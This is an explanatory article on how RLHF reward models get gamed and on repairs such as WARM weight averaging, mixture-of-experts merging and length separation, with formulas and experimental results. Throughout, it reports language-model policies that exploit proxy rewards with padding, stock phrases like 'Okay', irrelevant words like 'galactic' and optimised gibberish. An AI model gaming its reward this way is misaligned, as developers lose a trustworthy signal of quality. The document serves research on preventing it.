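# Making learned reward models harder to game: weight averaging, length separation, uncertainty estimates and adversarial training

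## What is a reward model, and how does a policy come to game it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model, called the policy, to raise the reward model's score. This saves human labour, since a network can score millions of responses that nobody has time to read. But the score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough on it ends up producing high-scoring responses that are no better than before, or are plainly bad. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation. Most attempts to fix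 the reward model itself average the weights of several reward models, separate length and style from quality, estimate how uncertain a score is, or search for high-scoring bad responses to train on.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Human annotators usually label the pairs, though another language model can also do it. Unlike the answer to a mathematical exercise, these labels are not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a confident wrong answer may be preferred.

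Developers build the reward model from a trained language model, whose final layer normally turns its internal representation into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes replacing that layer with a reward head, a single linear layer that outputs one number at the last token of the response.

Training then needs a link between scores and choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

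$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. Then $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the chosen response, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order.

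Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% chance that the first response is preferred as scores of 2 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no predictions, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, they had to shift the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't constrain the score of a response that resembles nothing in the training pairs, but the network still gives it one.

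### Two ways to push the score up

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_0$, the model it started as, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If the trained policy makes its typical responses a hundred times as likely as the starting model did, the KL divergence is about log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

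Best-of-N sampling needs no policy training at all. One draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This too amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Many papers treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other: however large N becomes, the true divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The approximation is good when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is the usual case for answers of any length.

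### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Checking whether a higher score still means a better answer requires a more accurate measure to compare against, and collecting enough human judgments to plot a smooth curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to score the policy's outputs.

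The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. One prompt asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, however, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. For this prompt, the best of 30,000 was a laboured definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored above "A sponge". This suggests that the gold model is an imperfect judge too.

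Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit those averages, one for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the average gold reward, set to zero for the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy. The subscripts stand for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how fast further optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the reward model's size and data, and each method has its own pair.

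With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where its slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero. Its height there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$.

| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | N, roughly | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
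| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

With these numbers, few people would sample enough to pass the peak. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d = 1.25$, which is about the best of 12, and halves its height. By the best of 1,400, the whole gain is gone. How much optimisation a reward model can withstand is therefore very sensitive to $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reward formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The authors acknowledge this, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

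Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. $\beta$ decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. Reward models of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

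These results are all relative to the gold model, so they leave out any gap between its labels and what people want. The policies in the experiment were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The paper states both limits.

### The same curve in later experiments

The pattern also appears in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

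*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clean law for the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work lacked. The attainable gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. They derived this from a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then checked the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On noiseless labels, the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variance, although plain $\log M$ did practically as well for the smallest proxy. A KL budget much larger than $\log M$ risks overoptimisation, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

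A more accurate reward model does not necessarily hold up better under optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict as text, and trained story-writing policies on those verdicts. A policy trained on a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict peaked at a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, as used in chess, and had dropped to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained on a version of the judge with no preference training was at 542. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs than judges that gave a bare verdict, but the bare-verdict judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

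In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on a Bradley-Terry reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while its reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay". In a parallel run on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

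### Where the errors come from

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, trace reward hacking to two sources, one of which is distribution shift. The reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs. As the policy trains, its responses move steadily away from the kind of text in those pairs, and their scores become unreliable and often extreme. Unfamiliarity alone does little harm, though. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used optimisation to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 on average, against 17.5 for reference answers from GPT-5. Random strings of tokens scored below zero.

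The other source is the labels. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 72.6% among InstructGPT's annotators, and note that tired or hurried people judge responses by length, bullet points or politeness. Such features are spurious cues, meaning that they are correlated with preferred responses in the data but don't make those responses good. The reward model learns to reward them anyway.

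These two sources bend the curve differently. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true score and the noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is on average 1 above average in truth. The policy improves by half as much as the proxy indicates, but further optimisation never makes it worse. Simple noise can therefore explain why gold gains lag behind proxy gains, but not why they reverse. A reversal requires the relation between proxy and gold to change outside the training data, and the authors expect this change to account for most of the $\beta$ term. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout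 the training pairs, the reward model extends the rule to lengths where it no longer holds, and the policy learns to write answers that are too long. This example involves both a cue in the labels and a shift in distribution, so the two causes are harder to separate in practice.

The four repairs target two sources of gaming, out-of-distribution responses and flawed labels. Weight averaging, as in WARM, is meant to address both by steadying the scores on unfamiliar responses and diluting the labelling errors that each training run memorises differently. ODIN separates length from quality to reduce the effect of spurious cues in the labels. Uncertainty penalties and adversarial training both address out-of-distribution responses. The penalties lower scores that rest on little evidence, while adversarial training, as in Adv-RM, finds bad responses that score high and adds them to the training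 pairs.

### Repairing the reward model or restraining the policy

All four repairs change the reward model. Other measures leave it as it is and limit how far the policy can exploit it. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. Reward clipping gives no extra reward for scores above a set ceiling. Early stopping ends training before quality falls.

Restraint selects a point on the gold-reward curve, while repairing the reward model changes the curve's shape. Gao and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence for this view. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. The penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Ramé and colleagues note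 that a KL penalty can also leave the policy undertrained and adds another setting to tune. Stopping at the peak also requires knowing where it is, which outside a synthetic experiment means going back to human judges.

One repair is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. By the 2022 formula, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward, if the coefficients stay constant from round to round. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, and retraining this way does not reduce the shortfall from plain noise.

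### Preference reward models in 2026

For mathematics and code, the field has largely replaced preference models with programs that compare an answer with a known solution or run a set of tests. These verifiable rewards allow much longer optimisation, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as now standard. Open-ended tasks cannot be checked this way. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the main new method for these tasks, the rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and combines into a score.

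DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped conventional scalar reward models and scores hard-to-verify tasks with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. Nvidia, by contrast, has kept a stage of training on human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model on human comparisons, citing evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe, in which the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt and good answers that are also short receive a bonus.

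Policies can game rubrics too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that even with a stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what somebody thought to write down, whereas a preference model can pick up qualities that are hard to list. They therefore support continuing to use preference models in counselling and fiction, even though policies can game them.

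## What does averaging the weights of several reward models change?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs in different orders make partly different mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes, and prediction ensembles of this kind are the most widely discussed way to make a reward model harder to game. But ten reward models take ten times the memory and computation of one, and reinforcement learning requires scores for new responses at every step.

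Weight averaging merges several reward models into one network by averaging each parameter across them, instead of combining their scores. The merged network takes no more compute to run than a single member. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to do this with reward models, in a method they named WARM (weight averaged reward models). They adapted it from "model soups", a 2022 method for image classifiers.

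### Building the average

The WARM experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries generated by variants of GPT-3. The reward model has to rank two summaries of the same post. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, reasoning step by step about each pair and picking the better summary. The reward models were PaLM-XXS networks. In slides on the work, Ramé and colleagues give approximate sizes of 340 billion parameters for the labelling model, 8 billion for the policy and 1 billion for the reward models.

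All the averaged reward models come from one pretrained language model. The researchers first fine-tuned it for 12,000 steps to imitate the preferred summaries. They then fitted a reward head by linear probing, which means training only that last layer and freezing the rest of the network. All later copies start with this head because a randomly initialised one tends to distort the features that the network learned in pretraining, which makes the networks harder to average.

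The researchers then run M separate fine-tunings on the same preference pairs, now with every parameter free to change. Each run uses the pairs in a different order. The learning rate is 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, is 5% or 10%. The runs can also start from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. The researchers call this last source of variety Baklava, because a diagram of it has a diamond shape, with paths that fan out from one pretrained model and meet again in the average. Much earlier checkpoints would make the reward models far less accurate.

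The last step is a plain mean of the M sets of parameters:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

These settings are a compromise, because averaging gains nothing if the runs are so similar that they have the same errors, but the runs can no longer be merged if they drift too far apart. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging snapshots from a single run, which takes less compute. This did worse because the early snapshots were inaccurate and the late ones were nearly identical.

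WARM saves no compute in training, which still takes M runs. But the runs don't need to exchange data, and a developer who searches for good training settings produces a set of such runs anyway.

### Why the merged network works at all

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Suppose one unit in a network responds to insults and another to arithmetic errors. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the network's parameters but not its outputs. If the original and swapped networks are averaged, both units respond weakly to both insults and errors, so later layers can no longer distinguish insults from errors.

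Networks trained from scratch end up with different arrangements of this kind, even if they start from the same random parameters, so averaging them fails. Pretraining on a large body of text determines most of the arrangement. Fine-tuning then changes the parameters only slightly, so the fine-tuned copies stay close enough to average.

The property that makes merging possible is linear mode connectivity. For two reward models with parameters $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and any mixing proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, it requires that

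$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-t)\,\phi_1 + t\,\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-t)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + t\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

Acc is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response at least as high as the rejected one. Under the inequality, an even mixture of two reward models that are 76% and 75% accurate is at least 75.5% accurate. The inequality is an observation about fine-tuned networks, and no theorem guarantees it for a new pair. It also only rules out a mixture that is less accurate than the average of the two models, whereas weight averaging is worth doing when the mixture outperforms both.

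To test this, Ramé and colleagues collected 92,000 pairs of summaries unlike those in training. The summaries came from PaLM-XS models after pretraining alone, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLHF. The inequality held for every kind of pair they tried, and mixtures of more varied reward models gained more. But merging two reward models added well under one percentage point, since nearly all the accuracies in these plots lie between 75.8% and 76.5%.

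### An ensemble counts runs, an average squares the count

On those test pairs, weight averages and prediction ensembles of the same two reward models were about equally accurate. Ramé and colleagues report in their slides that the average consistently matched or beat the ensemble, except when they skipped linear probing.

A very small model explains the similarity. Let a reward model's score for one feature be the product $\omega f$, where $f$ is how strongly the body of the network extracts the feature and $\omega$ is how strongly the reward head uses it. For two runs, the ensemble's score minus the weight average's score is

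$$\frac{\omega_1 f_1 + \omega_2 f_2}{2} - \frac{\omega_1+\omega_2}{2}\cdot\frac{f_1+f_2}{2} = \frac{(\omega_1-\omega_2)(f_1-f_2)}{4}$$

If the runs differ by 0.1 in both $\omega$ and $f$, the gap is 0.0025, which hardly matters. But if one run learned the feature completely ($\omega_1 = f_1 = 1$) and the other did not learn it at all ($\omega_2 = f_2 = 0$), the ensemble gives the feature a weight of 1/2 and the weight average gives it 1/4.

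Ramé and colleagues extend this to many features and many runs, building on earlier theory for classifiers. In their setup a response has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. It contains $F$ features, and feature $j$ appears in the input as $x^j \approx y\,z^j$, where $z^j$ is a fixed vector. Run $i$ either learns feature $j$ ($f_i^j = 1$) or doesn't ($f_i^j = 0$), and $p_j$ is the probability that it does. Given the features a run has learned, its best reward head is the sum of their vectors, $\omega_i = \sum_j f_i^j z^j$. The score from a single run is then

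$$r_i(x) \approx y\sum_{j=1}^{F} \big(f_i^j\big)^2\,|z^j|^2$$

The factor $f_i^j$ appears twice because the body has to extract the feature and the head has to use it. In a single run this makes no difference, since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$. A prediction ensemble averages the finished products, so each feature counts in proportion to the share of runs that learned it. Weight averaging takes the mean of each factor before multiplying, which squares that share. As the number of runs grows, the shares approach the probabilities:

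$$r_{\text{ensemble}}(x) \to y\sum_{j} p_j\,|z^j|^2, \qquad r_{\text{average}}(x) \to y\sum_{j} p_j^2\,|z^j|^2$$

Suppose 90% of runs learn to reward summaries that name the poster's main problem, and 20% learn to reward an accidental feature of the training data, such as a rare word that occurs in several preferred summaries. If the two features are equally strong, the ensemble gives the useful one 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times the weight of the accidental one. In the weight average, the ratio is 0.9²/0.2², or about 20.

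These values assume infinitely many runs. With $M$ independent runs, the expected weight is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$, so the ratio is about 7 for two runs, 12 for six and 15 for ten. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few runs. If similar assumptions hold at each of $L$ layers, the weight becomes $p^L$, so a deeper network would suppress rare features even more. Three layers would raise the ratio from 20 to 91.

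By the same arithmetic, averaging does not reduce a bias that every run learns. If longer summaries tend to win throughout the preference data, every run will learn to reward length, so $p = 1$ and $p^2 = 1$.

| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight in an ensemble | Weight in an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the main problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Accident of the data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

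Length even gains slightly on the useful feature, from 1.11 times its weight in the ensemble to 1.23 times in the weight average. A subtle quality that improves responses but is learned by only a fifth of the runs would lose much more, with length outweighing it 5 to 1 in the ensemble and 25 to 1 in the weight average. Squaring gives more relative weight to features that are easy to learn from the data, whether or not they make a response good.

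Ramé and colleagues compare this with research on invariance, where researchers look for patterns that hold across different environments because those are more likely to be causal. The comparison is somewhat generous, because all the runs in WARM train on the same preference pairs, so a cue can be present in every run and still be an artefact of that dataset.

The derivation also relies on the strong assumptions that features are orthogonal (they don't overlap), that each occupies its own part of the input with very little noise, and that a run learns a feature fully or not at all. The formula for the best reward head assumes unlimited training data, and the result describes two layers without the nonlinear steps that real networks have between them. No reward model meets these conditions, so 4.5 and 20 illustrate a tendency and are not predictions about PaLM.

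### Flipping a quarter of the labels

If weight averaging suppresses features that only some runs learn, it should also reduce memorisation of wrong labels. A network can fit a wrong label only by using an incidental detail of the mislabelled pair, and separate runs are likely to use different details. To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs. They trained reward models on the corrupted data and compared weight averages with prediction ensembles on four sets of pairs.

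| Test pairs | Weight average compared with ensemble | Accuracy in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | Much lower | 45–49% |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly lower | 89–90% |
| Held-out pairs like the training data | Equal or slightly higher | 77–78% |
| Unfamiliar summaries | Higher | 71–72% |

On the flipped pairs, lower accuracy is better, because it measures agreement with the wrong label. A reward model that had ignored those labels, and judged the pairs as well as it judged held-out ones, would have agreed with about 23% of them. The actual rate was nearly half, so each run had memorised many wrong labels, and averaging two runs removed only a small part of that memorisation. The ordering across the four sets still fits the theory, because the weight average did worse than the ensemble where memorising helps and better where it doesn't.

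The gains on unfamiliar summaries were again small. Weight averaging beat the ensemble by at most about 2 percentage points across the merged pairs of reward models. Flipping the labels had lowered accuracy by about 5 points, from the roughly 76% that similar reward models reached when trained on clean labels.

Random flips are also the kind of error this method handles best. Annotators who favour longer summaries make systematic errors, which the theory predicts averaging won't remove. The experiment supports the claim about random errors but didn't test systematic ones.

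### Under optimisation

How well a reward model holds up when a policy is optimized against it matters more than its accuracy on fixed pairs. To test this, the researchers used a larger PaLM-XS reward model as the gold reward, which they call the control reward. It was right on 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs, only about four points better than the reward models it was used to check, but its larger size and separate pretraining made it less likely to share their weaknesses.

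The experiment used ten reward models, trained on the clean labels and ranked by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries. WARM with M = 2 averages the weights of the best two, M = 6 the best six, and M = 10 all of them. The ensemble baseline combines the scores of the best two.

In the best-of-N tests, one policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and another wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. WARM chose summaries with a higher gold reward than either of the two best single reward models or their ensemble, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. Its choices beat a random summary in up to 92.5% of comparisons. In one of these tests, the single reward model ranked second for accuracy on unfamiliar pairs selected better summaries than the one ranked first, so even this measure is an unreliable way to choose a reward model.

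Best-of-N put little optimization pressure on any of the reward models, and results kept improving up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is only about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning took the policies to several hundred nats and beyond, and the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models raised the gold reward and delayed the collapse. WARM with two reward models also did clearly better than an ensemble of the same two.

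The best weight for the KL penalty was lower with WARM than with a single reward model. A policy trained with an averaged reward model can therefore move further from its starting point before the gold reward falls. Averaging changes the shape of the gold-reward curve, although Ramé and colleagues did not fit the 2022 scaling formulas to their results.

They suggest that smoother scores may be part of the reason. If averaging removes features that depend on incidental details of wording, small changes in wording should cause smaller jumps in the score, and reinforcement learning is more stable with a smoother reward. They don't report any measurement of smoothness.

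#### What the 79.4% win rate compares

In the paper's main result, a policy trained with WARM had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a single reward model, with PaLM-L judging their summaries. The WARM policy was trained for 3,500 steps using the weight average of six reward models. The other policy was trained for 3,000 steps using the most accurate single reward model.

The opponent was strong, since it used the best of ten reward models. Ramé and colleagues report that the policy trained with a single reward model won 98.5% of comparisons against the supervised model both policies started from, and the policy trained with WARM won 99.8%. The direct comparison between the two policies is more informative, because both of these win rates are too close to 100% to show much difference.

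However, the judge, PaLM-L, had also labelled the training data. If PaLM-L rates a certain style of summary more highly, the reward models learn to do the same, and the judge then counts that style as better quality. The win rate therefore measures how well a policy matches PaLM-L's preferences. The researchers cite evidence that these preferences agree with human ones about as well as people agree with each other, but no human compared these two policies.

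The researchers also chose the stopping point using the gold reward, which peaked at step 3,500. WARM keeps the gold reward high for longer, so a poorly chosen stopping point does less harm.

#### Why ten members did no better than six

With M = 10 the collapse came later than with M = 6, but the peak was no higher. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because of the order in which they added members. The seventh to tenth reward models were the least accurate on unfamiliar summaries, so adding them steadied the average but also diluted the contribution of the better ones. A separate test supports this explanation, because averages built from the best member down were more accurate than those built in random order or from the worst up. The toy model gives another reason to expect little gain from the extra members. Going from two members to six cuts the expected weight of the 20% feature from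 0.12 to about 0.07, and going on to ten cuts it only to about 0.06.

Ranking the members this way requires labelled pairs that resemble the policy's output. The 92,000 test pairs came from models of the same size as the policy, some already trained with RLHF. Few developers have such a set before reinforcement learning begins, and ranking the members on ordinary held-out pairs might lead to a worse selection.

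#### Why the ensemble had only two

The researchers limited the ensemble to two members to save compute, since each extra member has to score every response during training. The experiments therefore can't show whether a six-member ensemble would have matched the six-member average. Only the two-member comparison uses the same number of models for both methods. Comparing an average of six with an ensemble of two is still useful for a developer with a fixed amount of compute for scoring, because the average takes half as much compute to run.

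### What averaging cannot repair

Shared biases are the most serious limit. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, for example, WARM is likely to do so too. They suggest that dealing with such cues may require other methods, such as retraining the last layer.

Averaging reward models trained on different data might help. The paper proposes merging reward models from different groups of annotators, but doesn't test it. If one group rewards length and another is indifferent to it, not every run learns to reward length, so averaging would reduce the reward for length. Averaging would also weaken any value that only one group holds, which is hard to defend if that group is right. The paper also mentions unequal mixtures, which could produce reward models suited to different users.

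The reward models that WARM averages must also share an architecture and pretraining. This limits their variety, since whatever they inherited from pretraining is common to all of them. A prediction ensemble can combine reward models built from unrelated language models, whose errors are less likely to coincide.

Merging reward models also discards the disagreement between them, which an ensemble can use as a sign that a score is uncertain. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple mean of the scores often did about as well as rules that used the disagreement.

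### Averaged reward models in Google's Gemma

Google has used WARM to train Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage used improved versions of WARM and two related methods, one of which, WARP, averages the weights of policies. The averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, and the stage also used rewards from running code and from checking answers to math problems.

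That is good evidence that the method is practical at scale, but weak evidence about reward hacking. The account of the training omits how many reward models were averaged and what was improved. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, while its predecessor scored 1220. Google changed much else between the two versions, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from WARM.

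The reports before and after it are less specific. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a reward model about ten times as large as the policy. It also describes averaging models from runs with different training settings, but these are the models that the whole pipeline produces, and the description of the reward model doesn't mention averaging. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode for reasoning before answering. That description doesn't name WARM, so WARM's continued use is plausible but unconfirmed.

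### Merging parts of one reward model

More recent work does the merging within a single training run. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, are concerned that averaged reward models remain vulnerable when they have similar biases. Their method borrows from mixture-of-experts networks, which contain several alternative versions of a layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

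One alternative to WARM starts with a fine-tuned language model and makes eight copies of its feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately). One copy handles every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these supply the remaining 25%. After the model is trained on preference pairs, a weighted average merges the eight copies into one. The always-active copy keeps its 75% share, and a short calibration on 1,000 training pairs sets the shares of the others. The result is an ordinary reward model that takes no extra compute to run. The copies differ because they process different tokens, whereas WARM gets its variety from separate training runs.

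Fu and Xue tested this on small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. With a standard TinyLlama reward model, the policy's gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged reward model, it rose higher and finished well above the standard model's result. It was also generally higher than with a three-member WARM, but it still declined after its peak.

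Comparing the merged reward model with the unmerged network shows the effect of averaging more directly. With six routed experts active, the gold reward under the merged model reached a higher peak and then declined, while under the unmerged network it mostly kept rising. With four, merging led to faster gains in gold reward and a fairly stable plateau. Averaging the experts therefore reduces the compute needed for scoring but can make the reward model easier to game, depending on the settings. When the always-active copy had a share of only 10%, the proxy score climbed late in training as the gold reward fell.

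These reward models were weak. The standard TinyLlama version picked the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is below chance, and the merged version with six active experts did so in 57.6%. The gold reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so a bias in that data would raise both scores and go undetected. Fu and Xue describe less reliance on spurious cues as an intended effect of merging, not a guaranteed one. All eight experts start as identical copies and train on the same preference pairs, so if those pairs consistently favor longer responses, every expert can learn that preference and the merged model can keep it.

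## How can a reward model be trained not to pay for length?

A preference for length is the clearest example of a bias that every training run can share, so weight averaging does not remove it. In the four preference datasets discussed below, the chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 66% of pairs. Policies easily exploit this bias because they can write longer responses without knowing anything about the subject.

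### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes simply from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD consists of synthetic conversations. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

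The researchers sorted the responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin, where length hardly differs. On WebGPT, the gains within bins made up only 2% of the total rise in reward. They made up 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before training.

They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

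$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. A simulated judge built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting policies to the supervised starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judge may also favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding moves a policy far from its starting point, so adding description may be the way to write more that incurs the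 smallest penalty. Without the penalty, the length-trained policies won only 53% and 51% of comparisons on those two datasets. Some of the extra length apparently improved the responses, which complicates any attempt to remove it.

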